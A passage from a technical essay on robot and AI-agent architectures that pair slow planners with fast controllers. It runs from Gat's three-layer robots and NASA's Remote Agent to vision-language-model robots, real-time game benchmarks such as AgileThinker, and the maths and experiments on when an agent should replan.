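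A simulated version ran for more than 20 hours in total, collecting rock samples and photographing wandering "martians". In one run, its planner calculated that the fuel would not last for another sample and recommended going home to refuel. On the way, the robot met an obstacle that its cameras had missed and drove around it. The planner did not need information about the detour, because it recommended only where to go and other layers handled the steering.

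Gat's main argument for treating plans as advice is that a late planner then cannot delay a fast reaction. He contrasts ATLANTIS with Jonathan Connell's SSS, another three-layer design, which put the symbolic planner inside the control loop and then needed a special table of responses to bypass it when the robot had to react quickly. Gat also states that ATLANTIS still controls a robot quite capably with its deliberator removed. His evidence is an indoor robot that navigated with a controller and a simple sequencer. This supports the claim for navigation, but it is not a comparison of the same robot on the same task with and without its planner.

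Each interface has a drawback. A sequencer that calls the planner has to detect when it needs the planner, and it may fail to if the trouble lies several steps ahead. A planner that leads can anticipate such trouble, but the robot then depends more on a plan that may be out of date. Gat points out that the two can be combined, since a 3T sequencer can query a planner and an ATLANTIS sequencer can request a complete plan. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues designed 3T so that the planner and the sequencer could both edit the agenda while the robot was working, though they had not yet implemented this.

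### Alfred in the maze

Gat's worked example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot about 30 centimetres across, which competed in two events at the 1993 robot contest of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Its controller ran on a small onboard computer, and its sequencer and deliberator ran on an Apple laptop strapped on top. The serial cable between the two computers could carry roughly a thousand characters a second. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days.

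The controller, written in fewer than 200 lines of code, kept Alfred away from obstacles and could find, line up with and follow a wall. Following a wall was difficult because if Alfred turned too far towards it, the sonar pulse bounced away and the wall appeared much farther off than it was. A simple feedback loop would then steer even further towards the wall and hit it. Alfred therefore ignored any reading much longer than the last known distance and returned to the heading it remembered from its last good reading. If it travelled two metres without another good reading, it stopped.

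When an obstacle was directly ahead, the controller could not determine which way to turn, so a higher layer chose the direction.

Alfred came second in the first event without doing any planning. It had to leave a furnished office through a door that opened one to three minutes after the start and could be in any of three places. Alfred first wandered for a minute, recording how far it got in each direction, to estimate where it was. The sequencer then sent it to the middle of the room, pointed it at one possible door and switched on a behaviour that held a heading while avoiding obstacles. If Alfred was still inside when the time limit for that door ran out, it tried the next one.

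The second event did need planning. Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it, and it had an accurate map but not its own starting position. The sequencer made Alfred find a wall, follow it for two metres to check that it was not an obstacle, and record every turn. After each turn, the deliberator compared the record with the map. Once the record matched only one place, the deliberator could identify Alfred's position and plan routes by trying every possibility, which was feasible because the maze was small. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although someone had to tell it when the coffeepot was nearby because it had no sensor to detect one.

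Gat calls the deliberator's algorithms "trivial and uninteresting" by the standards of AI and considers that the point of the design. The planner had only a small problem to solve because it had dependable behaviours and a sequencer beneath it. One contest is weak evidence for the architecture, especially since the maze was full of walls and Alfred was good at following them. Alfred's code also didn't keep strictly to the architecture's rules. Its wandering routine ran in the controller, although Gat says it belonged in the sequencer because of the way it used memory.

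### A planner in space

NASA gave the same ideas a harder test in May 1999, when its Remote Agent software controlled the probe Deep Space 1 for parts of several days. A planner turned mission goals into a timed schedule, and an executive, the equivalent of a sequencer, carried it out using a language that Gat had developed from Alfred's code. A third program, Livingstone, diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft. The ordinary flight software still handled fast control. Gat, writing before the flight, describes the spacecraft work as a mixture of the two interfaces, in which the sequencer requests a complete plan and then executes it. Planning was slow on the flight computer, so each schedule included time for the planner to make the next one while the executive continued with the current one.

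On the second day, the executive failed to switch off the ion engine on schedule. Two of its processes were waiting for each other, a fault that depended on exact timing and had not shown up in ground tests. Engineers halted the experiment, found the cause and ran a shorter scenario on 21 May, in which Remote Agent responded correctly to simulated faults, including a stuck thruster.

The failure came from the code that coordinated processes running at the same time. A system that stops to think does not need such code. The planner had been fast enough, and its plan was sound. Remote Agent's layers also described the spacecraft in different ways, which made them harder to integrate and check. NASA researchers later developed a framework called IDEA that used a single representation throughout.

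### Vision-language models above fast motor policies

Robot companies have returned to separating slow planning from fast control, now using neural networks that learn most of what engineers used to write by hand. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, usually does the planning. A motor policy, a network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements, handles the control. Many companies call the planner System 2 and the controller System 1, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow and fast thinking. The figures in the table come from the companies themselves.

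| System | Slow part | Fast part | What passes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix, February 2025 | 7 to 9 updates a second | 200 commands a second | One list of numbers |
| GR00T N1, March 2025 | 10 updates a second | 120 commands a second | Features of the image and the instruction |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5, October 2025 | A new instruction for each step of a task | Movements lasting a few seconds each | Instructions in ordinary language |

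*Helix*, an announcement from the robot's maker, Figure, describes a slow model with 7 billion parameters and a fast one with 80 million, each running on its own onboard processor. The slow model condenses the scene and the spoken instruction into a vector, or list of numbers, and overwrites it in shared memory with each update. The fast model reads the latest vector along with newer camera images of its own, and issues 22 to 29 control commands for every update from the slow model.

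The vector is always based on a slightly older image than the one the fast model is using. During training, Figure fed the two models images from different moments, offset by the delay it expected on the real robot, so the fast model learned to work with slightly outdated goals. Because the two models were trained together, the vector contains whatever proved useful to the fast model, and a person cannot read it.

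In January 2026, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* described a third network added beneath the other two. This network keeps the robot balanced and issues joint commands 1,000 times a second, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In a demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, a sequence of 61 actions. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that Figure gave no error rates and did not say how many attempts the footage took.

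Figure tested the newest version, Helix 2.5, in 30 unfamiliar homes, where robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, according to IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch. Pretraining on a large collection of recorded human behaviour raised the success rate from 8 to 56 per cent, with the architecture and everything else held constant, so the gain came from the training data. Neither Helix announcement includes a test with the slow model removed, frozen or slowed down, so Figure's results do not show how much the split between slow and fast models contributes to the robot's performance.

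NVIDIA's GR00T, an openly available model for humanoid robots, passes more information to its motor module. In *GR00T N1* (2025), the motor module can draw on the vision-language model's internal features for every part of the image and every word of the instruction. It produces 16 actions per run, and each run takes 63.9 milliseconds on a datacentre processor. At 120 commands a second, a run lasts about 7.7 control periods, which gives an inference delay of 7 control steps when rounded down. If runs follow one another, the system can start at most about 16 a second, so the robot acts on new images far less often than it receives commands.

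NVIDIA tried taking features from a middle layer of the slow language model and skipping the layers after it. This made the system faster and raised its success rate, so the skipped layers were no help, at least for producing movements. NVIDIA (2026) kept the two-part design in GR00T N1.7, released in April, with a newer vision-language model that breaks tasks into steps.

Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) is the closest of these systems to 3T. A reasoning model called the orchestrator splits a job into steps, checking outside information first if necessary, such as the weather forecast when the job is to pack a suitcase for London. It sends each step to an action model as a plain sentence, such as an instruction to pack the rain jacket, and determines when the step is finished. People can read everything that passes between the two models.

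The action model can also write out short thoughts before it moves. In tests by Google's team on real robots, it got considerably further through multi-step tasks with this thinking switched on than with it off. The team thinks that turning "sort the clothes" into "move the gripper left" and then into motion is easier to learn than going straight from the instruction to the motion. The test covered only reasoning inside the fast part, so it doesn't show what the orchestrator contributes.

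However, reasoning does not help with every kind of action. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that turning on thinking mode in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, when they were acting as robot controllers, improved perception and planning but significantly lowered success on tasks that needed precise action, such as alignment and navigation. As a possible cause, the paper suggests that long reasoning interferes with simple movements. If the result holds more widely, it is a reason to keep reasoning out of the fast layer even when there is time for it.

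### How slow the slow part is

Helix's slow model updates its output every 110 to 140 milliseconds, which was the speed of the sequencer in 3T. It is not a deliberator by Gat's definition, because no behaviour is likely to start and finish between two of its updates. If a reasoning model took 40 seconds to think in its place, Helix's fast policy would issue 8,000 commands based on the same vector. The policy was trained with a gap matched to Helix's normal delay, and Figure has published nothing to suggest that it would work with one this long.

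A slow reasoning model would therefore fit better above a system like Helix than in place of its System 2. Google's orchestrator sits roughly there, but it also does work that Gat gave to the sequencer, such as deciding whether a step has succeeded. If the same model has to reason at length and check progress, the checks may have to wait for the reasoning. A robot that has dropped the rain jacket could continue the packing motions without it until the orchestrator's next check. The older designs avoided this by having the controller detect the failure and a separate sequencer respond within tenths of a second. Helix's fast model provides a partial substitute by estimating what percentage of the task is complete, but Figure describes this as a way to time the switch to the next behaviour.

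It is still unclear how much a better reasoning model improves a robot built this way. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) surveys more than a dozen models intended for the slow role and treats each as only a candidate until someone has shown its value in a complete system. A high score on questions about images is not enough evidence, because the fast policy may be unable to carry out a better plan or may do just as well with a worse one.

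## Pairing a slow language model with a fast one

Robot companies have published little about what the slow half of their systems contributes. Researchers can study this more easily in a game, where they can remove either half or speed up the world and play again. In some game experiments, the fast half is also a language model that answers without long reasoning, so the slow half can guide it in ordinary text. The most thorough of these experiments uses the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, three games that Wen and colleagues built to keep running while the agent reasons.

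### Three games and a token clock

In Freeway, the player crosses eight lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if hit by a car. In Snake, the player steers a snake towards apples that disappear after a fixed number of steps. The snake grows with every apple and dies if it runs into a wall, an obstacle or its own body. In Overcooked, two cooks make onion soup in a shared kitchen. The second cook is a script that chooses at random between putting onions in pots and leaving them on a counter. A game lasts at most 100 steps. The researchers scaled the scores so that 1 is the best result any agent achieved in that game and 0 is the worst.

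Each game has three levels of difficulty. The researchers made Freeway harder by lengthening the shortest safe route across the road, Snake by adding obstacles, and Overcooked by extending a counter that the cooks have to walk around.

The games measure time in tokens, advancing one step each time the agent has had time to generate 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens, depending on the setting. Fewer tokens per step means more time pressure. If the agent has no decision ready, the game applies a default action. In Freeway and Snake the player continues in the same direction, which in Snake eventually causes a collision. In Overcooked the cook stands still, which only wastes time.

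Wen and colleagues ran each agent 32 times in every setting, with eight versions of the game and four runs on each. They built their agents from two models by the Chinese company DeepSeek:

- The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning. It looks at the latest state of the game and chooses one action per step, within a token limit that fits inside the step.
- The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It takes as many steps as it needs to write a sequence of moves, then executes them. If a plan takes 20,000 tokens and the game moves every 8,000, the game has moved twice before the plan is ready, which is an inference delay of 2.
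- AgileThinker runs both models at once. R1 reasons continuously about an earlier state of the game. Towards the end of each step, V3 receives the newest state and everything R1 has written so far, finished or not, and chooses the move.

In AgileThinker, V3's instructions include the turn on which R1 started. They describe R1's text as a strategic reference that V3 may depart from if the situation has changed. Gat's robots similarly treated plans as advice.

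### When two models beat one

The table gives average scores over the three games at medium difficulty.

| Tokens per step | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The reactive agent's score stays the same because its 4,000-token limit fits within even the shortest step. The planning agent's score falls from 0.92 to 0.05, while AgileThinker's falls from 0.90 to 0.58.

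The planning agent's score collapses earlier in some games than in others. At 16,000 tokens per step, it had already dropped from 0.96 to 0.40 in Snake but was still perfect in Overcooked. The default actions probably explain part of this. The cook stands still while R1 reasons, so the plan still starts from the right position, whereas the snake keeps moving.

The reactive agent's score drops most as the games get harder. With 8,000 tokens per step, its average falls from 0.89 on the easy games to 0.15 on the hard ones, while AgileThinker's falls from 0.88 to 0.50. Adding R1 therefore gained nothing on the easy games.

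Pairing the models helps most when a game needs planning and R1 has time to start a plan but not to finish it. With 32,000 tokens per step, R1 alone did slightly better than AgileThinker. At 4,000, V3 alone beat AgileThinker in Snake, by 0.48 to 0.42. The researchers also tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, in both roles on the hard games. At 4,000 tokens per step, its fast mode alone won in Freeway and Overcooked and was slightly ahead on average, by 0.42 to 0.39. Wen and colleagues describe AgileThinker as consistently better than either agent alone, which is too strong a claim for the settings with the least time per step. With only eight versions of each game, differences of a few hundredths mean little, but AgileThinker's lead at 8,000 tokens per step is far too large to be chance.

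### A snake and two apples

In one game of Snake, V3 on its own goes for the nearest apple at step 3. The move leads into a trap, and three steps later the snake cannot avoid a collision.

R1 on its own is still reasoning about the board as it was at step 1, so the default action moves the snake left. R1 correctly reasons that eating the apple now would lead to a collision later and that the apple will last long enough to be left for now. But it has no information about how far the snake has travelled in the meantime, so when it executes its plan, the snake hits a wall.

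In AgileThinker, V3 finds the warning about the apple in R1's unfinished reasoning, checks it against the current board and steers the snake up towards a safer apple. R1's exact moves went out of date as soon as the snake moved, but its conclusion about the apple remained true for several steps. This suggests that a slow model should pass down reasons and goals as well as moves, since reasons and goals tend to stay valid longer.

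### Cutting the reasoning short, or turning it into code

A simpler option is to use R1 alone and force an answer when time runs out. When Wen and colleagues tried this with a limit of 4,000 tokens, R1 averaged 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3. R1 produced sensible moves mainly when it finished within the limit, and otherwise it usually produced no move. Raising the limit to 8,000 tokens helped in two of the games. R1 then scored 0.66 in medium Overcooked, compared with V3's 0.37, and 0.22 in medium Snake, compared with V3's 0.49. It still scored zero in medium Freeway. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model with a built-in setting for how much to reason, often exceeded the limit the researchers gave it.

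R1 can also write its plan as a short program that takes the current state of the game and returns a move. The program runs at every step, so it provides closed-loop control without a second language model.

The code agent did well in Freeway, where its program can simply search through the possible sequences of moves. It scored 0.96 there with 16,000 tokens per step, and on the hard version it scored 0.53 to AgileThinker's 0.51. In Snake it never got above 0.23 at medium difficulty. Snake has no such simple solution, and a typical program looked only five moves ahead, too few to see many of the traps. In Overcooked, R1 kept replacing its program, and the new one sometimes had different priorities. One program put an onion in an empty pot before serving finished soup, and another did the reverse, so the cook went back and forth between the two jobs.

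### Sharing time between the models

AgileThinker's designers have to choose when V3 starts within each step. If it starts late, it can read more of R1's reasoning but has fewer tokens left for its own answer. With 8,000 tokens per step, Wen and colleagues tried allowances for V3 from 500 to 8,000. With 500, V3 could not properly use R1's advice. The best allowance was about 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in Snake and Overcooked, close to the most V3 tended to use without a limit. AgileThinker beat both single agents over a wide range of allowances, so a rough estimate of the best allowance is enough.

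Two models running side by side also generate more text than one, which might have explained the whole advantage. The researchers therefore made V3 and R1 take turns, using no more tokens together than a single agent. AgileThinker then scored 0.72 in Freeway, 0.58 in Snake and 0.85 in Overcooked, compared with 0.84, 0.54 and 0.92 when both models ran in parallel. The best single agent in each game scored 0.32, 0.49 and 0.37, so most of the gain comes from dividing the work.

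Finally, they replaced the token clock with wall-clock time. DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 seconds per token, so they set each step to six minutes, enough time to generate roughly 8,000 tokens.

| Game | AgileThinker | Reactive agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Snake | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The results match those from the token clock, but six minutes is a long time between moves in a game of Snake. Even 4,000 tokens would take more than three minutes at that speed. A current model writing 69 tokens a second would produce them in just under a minute, which is still too slow for the hospital corridor.

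### What the slow model passes down

AgileThinker's fast model reads partial reasoning, which is available at any moment. But early reasoning may contain little advice. In an example from Freeway, R1 spends its opening paragraphs restating the rules and noting that it has to check the cars. Many developers also don't let outside programs read their models' reasoning, so Wen and colleagues could not build AgileThinker with models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

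In a reduced version of AgileThinker built with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fast model saw only finished plans. This version scored 0.26 in medium Freeway with 4,000 tokens per step, compared with 0.12 for reacting alone and 0.05 for planning alone. The DeepSeek version, in which the fast model also reads partial reasoning, scored 0.62 in the same setting, but the models differ, so these scores don't show how much of the gap is due to reading partial reasoning.

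A slow model's plan arrives late unless the model prepares it in advance. In *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (Tang, Allen and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model keeps a draft plan up to date while a small trained controller carries out the current instruction. When the controller signals that it has finished, the planner only has to write out the next instruction, which takes a few tokens. With GPT-4o as the planner, the pair scored 11.7 on a Minecraft task of finding a diamond, compared with 10.4 for GPT-4o choosing every action itself and 8.2 for the controller alone. The pair's lead was larger in the cooperative puzzle game Pico Park, where it scored 70, compared with 50 for GPT-4o alone and 31 for the controller alone.

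The fast part can be ordinary code instead of a language model. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPT-Agent, which plays a harder version of Overcooked that advances every quarter of a second. Its fast part is a finite-state machine, a hand-written program with a fixed response to each kind of situation. The slow model studies its teammate's habits and the score so far, then writes code that changes the program's rules. If no new code arrives, the program keeps using the old rules.

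With R1 as the slow model and scripted partners, DPT-Agent scored 74, while two standard agent designs scored about 21 each. Zhang and colleagues then tested the agents with 68 students as partners, using the smaller model GPT-4o-mini. In one kitchen, DPT-Agent scored 112 and the other two designs scored 99 and 98, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other kitchen, it scored 161 against 115 and 120. For these games, the researchers had also given the other two designs a finite-state machine, so part of DPT-Agent's earlier lead may have come from having a program that can act without waiting for the language model. They also concede that DPT-Agent does not consistently beat the plain finite-state machine, and that weaker models often write code that does not work.

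The fast model can run the conversation and call the slow one when needed. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes a sleep coach made of a Talker, which chats with the user, and a Reasoner, which plans. The Reasoner stores its plans and its beliefs about the user in a shared memory. The Talker can reply using the latest entry, which may be out of date, or wait for the Reasoner to finish, for example when the user asks for a complete coaching plan. The evaluation consisted of example conversations.

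Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, an announcement from an AI company, describes a live model that takes in speech and video in 200-millisecond slices and can pass a difficult question, along with the whole conversation, to a reasoning model in the background. The live model keeps talking in the meantime and works the results in as they arrive. On BigBench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 75.7 to 96.5 per cent with the background model switched on. The test proceeds in turns, however, so it measures the quality of the answers but not whether they arrive while the user still needs them. Such an arrangement also shares a weakness with a robot sequencer that calls its planner, because the fast model has to detect when it needs help.

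The slow model can advise the fast one without using words. *The Latent Bridge* (Li and Shi, 2026) connects two models through a small trained network that converts the slow model's internal activity into input for the fast one. The slow model needed about 1.5 seconds for each piece of advice, while the fast one acted 15 times a second. Across seven Atari games, this channel did significantly better than text in two and about the same in the other five. Using both at once never helped and sometimes ruined the score.

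The choice of game mattered more than the choice of channel. When written advice improved the fast model's play, the trained channel usually did too, and when one was useless or harmful, so was the other. In River Raid, a shooting game, the fast model scored 994 alone, 639 with written advice and 566 with the trained channel. A designer can therefore use written advice to test, with little effort, whether a task benefits from slow advice before building anything more elaborate.

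### The missing sequencer

In three-layer robots, the sequencer checked whether each step had worked, recorded what the robot had already tried and switched to another method when one failed. Most of these language model pairs have a slow part and a fast part but do only some of the sequencer's work.

The slow model can take on just part of the work, such as checking whether a job is done. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes an Overcooked player built from GPT-3.5, a smaller language model and a set of movement scripts. GPT-3.5 worked out what the human partner meant by a command such as "one more" and checked periodically whether the player had carried it out. With 60 volunteers, the player averaged 116 points over four kitchens, compared with 81 without GPT-3.5 and 69 without the smaller model.

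The check mattered in a separate test. A partner asked once for a particular soup, and the player without GPT-3.5 kept making it after the only order for it was gone. But the check runs in the slow model, so the player may be late to detect that it has finished.

Detecting failure is harder. Tang and colleagues trained their controller to signal when an instruction is complete, but not when it has become impossible. To make the training data, they had a language model look at stretches of recorded play and write instructions that matched what the controller had just done, so every example ends in success. If the controller is trying to open a door that has no key, the planner has to notice the problem from the images. A sequencer would have had a test for this failure and a second method to try.

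None of the pairs above has a firm rule for discarding outdated advice. In AgileThinker, V3 has to determine whether R1's reasoning still applies, and no other part of the program checks the result. Li and Shi's fast model uses each piece of advice for about 15 actions, until the next piece replaces it. If the slow model stalled, the fast one would keep using the last advice indefinitely. Gat's rule that stored information must expire after a set time would prevent this, but it would sometimes discard advice that was still good.

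*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026), a study of the shooting game Doom, describes the closest thing to a full sequencer. A small model chooses a command every half second. A separate program calls a reasoning model only when there are signs of trouble, such as several commands that the game could not carry out or a player that has hardly moved for five seconds. The game continues during the reasoning, so a 12-second thought uses up 12 seconds of play. In one version, the reasoning model's command stays in force until the game reports it done or impossible, the player suddenly takes heavy damage, or 45 seconds pass.

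These rules made the player stick to a command, which let it cover more of the map and open more doors. A fixed command to explore, issued under the same rules without any reasoning, had a similar effect, though the player died more often. No version reached the exit in 33 games. One reason was that the game's description did not distinguish locked doors from ordinary closed ones, and a sequencer can only test for what its sensors report. When Bailo told the reasoning model that some doors need keys, it mistook ordinary doors for locked ones.

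### Small games, old models and a fixed split

The three games in the Real-Time Reasoning Gym are much simpler than a hospital corridor. V3 receives an exact description of the game at every step and chooses among a handful of moves, so the scores don't account for the time and errors of interpreting a camera image. The main results also come from models that were current in early 2025. A faster reasoning model would finish more of its plans in time, so planning alone would collapse only under tighter time limits.

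Newer models still do worse in real time, though. In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), a collection of real-time computer tasks, GPT-6 Luna passed 6.0 per cent of the tasks at normal speed and 29.8 per cent when the world paused until the model acted.

AgileThinker also divides the time in each step between its two models in the same way throughout a game. When the snake is in the open, R1 could use nearly the whole step, but when the snake has only two exits left, V3 might need longer to choose the next move. Schneider and colleagues criticise this fixed split. In their test, which ran AgileThinker with a far smaller model, it earned only 18 per cent of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks.

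## Deciding when to replan

Once a slow model has produced a plan, the agent needs a replanning trigger, a rule for when to start a new one. AgileThinker's reasoning model planned continuously, the Doom player called its reasoning model only when there were signs of trouble, and many agent programs ask the model again after every action. An agent should replan often enough that its plan still fits the world, but not so often that it spends its time planning instead of acting.

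### The best interval for a timer

The simplest trigger is a timer. Suppose an agent stops for p seconds to plan, follows the plan for T seconds, then stops to plan again. As before, λ is the average rate of random changes that would ruin a plan. Planning takes up about p/T of the agent's time. The chance that a change arrives while the agent is following a given plan is about λT. On average it arrives halfway through, so the agent spends the remaining T/2 seconds on a ruined plan. Adding the two losses gives

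share of time lost ≈ p/T + λT/2

A shorter interval increases the first term and a longer one increases the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2p/λ)

If planning takes 20 seconds and a relevant change occurs every ten minutes on average, the best interval between plans is about 155 seconds. The agent then loses about 26 per cent of its time, half to planning and half to following invalidated plans. The interval does not have to be exact, since halving or doubling it raises the loss only to 32 per cent. The best interval grows with the square root of planning time, so an agent that takes four times as long to plan should wait only twice as long between plans.

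An agent that noticed every change immediately, and replanned only then, would lose about 3 per cent of its time, since it would spend 20 seconds planning roughly every ten minutes. An agent that replans on a timer loses much more because the timer runs whether or not anything has changed. At the best interval, more than three-quarters of its new plans replace one that still worked, and when a change does ruin a plan, the agent keeps following it for over a minute on average.

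The formula holds only if λT is small, so that most plans finish before a relevant change occurs. With a change every 20 seconds, it would give an impossible loss of 141 per cent. When changes are that frequent, many plans are out of date before the agent can start them. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) reports route-planning problems in which a plan could expire before the search for it had finished, so an agent that kept replanning might never leave its starting point.

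The model also assumes that the agent does not act while it plans, although many systems do. It treats p as constant, but *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that replanning slows down during a long task as the language model's input grows, so an interval that suits the first few minutes may be too short an hour later.

The 3 per cent figure holds only if detection takes no time and is never wrong. Each false alarm adds another 20 seconds of planning, and one every 90 seconds is enough to cancel the monitor's whole advantage over the timer. A language model that spends two seconds checking the scene before every ten-second action takes up a sixth of the agent's time, even if it never finds anything wrong.

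### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers studied this trade-off in the 1990s using Tileworld, a simulated world that Pollack and Ringuette designed for comparing such strategies (*Introducing The Tileworld*, 1990). A simulated robot moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and scoring points for each hole it fills with tiles. Objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter chooses, so a hole may vanish while the robot is on its way, or a better one may open up nearby.

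An agent's commitment is how far it follows its plan before reconsidering. A bold agent finishes its plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every step. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to vary the agent's commitment, the time it took to plan and the speed at which the world changed. Bold agents did better when planning was slow, but cautious agents caught up when planning was quick and the world changed fast.

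The toy model would predict both results, since slow planning favours long intervals between replans and fast change favours short ones. But Kinny and Georgeff's agent saw the whole world perfectly and instantly. A hospital cart has to work out from camera images whether the bed has moved, and it can't see round corners.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a version of Tileworld where the agent also had to watch its fuel and could earn extra points by matching a tile's shape to its hole. Her agents screened out new options that conflicted with their current plans, unless an option looked important enough to override the screening. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination.

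The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, but the difference was largest at intermediate rates and not statistically significant at either extreme. In the slowest world, agents usually had enough time to consider every option, so screening saved little, and scores varied widely because the agent sometimes completed every task. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything. Pollack attributes the peak at intermediate rates to two opposing effects. As the world changes faster, time spent reconsidering does more harm, but so does ignoring a good opportunity, because the agent completes a smaller share of its tasks and needs each one more.

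An agent's commitment to its plan can also vary during a run. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge (2001) built an agent that estimated before each step whether reconsidering was likely to be worthwhile. It was given the rate at which holes appeared, but not where or when they would appear. When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. When planning took four time steps, it did about as well as the bold agent with far fewer moves.

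One of their results contradicts the square-root rule. As planning became slower, the adaptive agent kept to its plans for less time, not more. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent plans, so it has to reconsider sooner. That is a good reason to distrust a plan that took a long time to make, but reconsidering also takes longer when planning is slow. Their general theory makes a deduction for that time, whereas the rule they used in Tileworld only compares the distance to the current hole with an estimate based on how many new holes have probably appeared. The missing deduction probably explains much of the contradiction.

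### Replanning when nothing else changes

Tileworld's planner made good plans that could fail only if the world changed. A language model's plan can be wrong from the start, so the model can have reason to replan even when nothing around it changes. Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *Using Vision Language Models as Closed-Loop Symbolic Planners for Robotic Applications* by testing robots on tabletops where only the robot moved anything.

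The robot had to put objects in a basket or on a plate while following rules about their order, such as placing the lemon before the orange. In the hardest task, it had to make a fruit salad for someone who disliked sour fruit. A vision-language model wrote a list of pick-and-place actions, and a conventional motion planner carried them out. The researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on four tasks, with 50 random starting arrangements for each task.

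The control horizon is the number of planned actions the robot executes before the model makes a new plan. The experiments tested horizons of two actions, half the task and the whole task. The model also replanned whenever an action failed, so with the longest horizon it replanned only after a failure. By default, the model had a warm start, meaning its instructions included the previous plan and the result of each action so far. The table gives the average share of trials the robot completed correctly across all 12 combinations of model and task.

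| When the model replanned | With a warm start | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 25% |
| Only after a failed action | 40% | – |
| Halfway through the task | 50% | 26% |
| Every two actions | 55% | 32% |

Replanning every two actions gave the best result in 10 of the 12 cases, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. The experiment was too small to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the control horizon does not matter much if the model gets a warm start. With 50 trials each, two success rates near 50 per cent have to differ by about 20 percentage points to reach significance, and replanning every two actions beat replanning halfway by only five or six points on average. Reliably detecting a five-point gain would take about 1,600 trials of each version.

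The count of two also appears to come from comparing the best version with the runner-up. Compared with replanning only after a failure, replanning every two actions was significantly better in seven cases and significantly worse in one. It also beat replanning halfway in 10 of 12 cases. If those two methods were equally good and the cases were independent, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4 per cent of the time. The cases are not fully independent, because they share models and tasks.

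Frequent replanning therefore probably helped, but perhaps not because the horizon was shorter. The versions with shorter horizons could also make more plans. On a task of 12 actions, the model could make 12 plans if it replanned every two actions, four if it replanned halfway, and only two if it replanned after failures. The last version had one chance to recover from a mistake, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts. A fairer test would give every version the same number of attempts after a failed action.

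Replanning can introduce mistakes as well as fix them, so the best horizon depends on which a particular model does more often. In the easiest task, Llama completed 80 per cent of trials when it replanned only after failures but 31 per cent when it replanned every two actions. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) found a clearer benefit from frequent replanning for planners that use a learned simulation of the world instead of a language model. These planners did about 20 per cent better when they planned at every step than at every fifth step.

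### Keeping what the old plan got right

Warm starts made a larger difference than the horizon. They raised the completion rate in 21 of 24 comparisons. The average increase in those 21 was 28 percentage points, and 13 of the increases were significant. Without a warm start, the model plans from scratch each time and may repeat a placement that has just failed, because its instructions don't include the failure. An agent program can provide the old plan and the results so far with only slightly longer input.

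A model given its old plan as a warm start also tends to keep that plan's errors. Models with a warm start were less likely to introduce new violations of the ordering rules, but in 16 of the 24 comparisons they were also less likely to correct existing ones. An agent that keeps failing in the same way may therefore do better if it makes one new plan from only the goal and the current scene.

A related choice is whether to repair a plan or replace it. The theoretical paper *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) argues for repairing shallow damage and replanning after deep damage, where depth depends on how many later steps rely on the broken one. A break at a random point in a ten-step plan means rechecking 5.5 steps on average if each step depends on the one before, but only one if the steps are independent. Tewari's model also implies that if replanning used no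 resources, the only reason to keep a worse plan would be that others rely on it. For example, the hospital cart might have booked a lift and told a porter when to expect it, so switching to a slightly faster route could cause more trouble than it saves.

### Planning beyond what the agent can see

An agent that can see only part of its surroundings also has to choose how far ahead to plan. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) compares two approaches in text-based worlds. Conservative agents relied only on what they had observed, so they planned as far as the next unexplored room. Aggressive agents guessed the missing facts, planned all the way to the goal and replanned only when an action failed.

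The aggressive and conservative agents solved a similar share of the problems. In a maze of nine rooms, the aggressive agents saved few model calls when they had nothing to base their guesses on. When they were given accurate statistics about the floor plans, such as that one room lay west of another 83 per cent of the time, they needed about 40 per cent fewer calls than the conservative agents, though they still made more failed attempts. The conservative agents never received the statistics, so the saving reflects better information as well as greater commitment.

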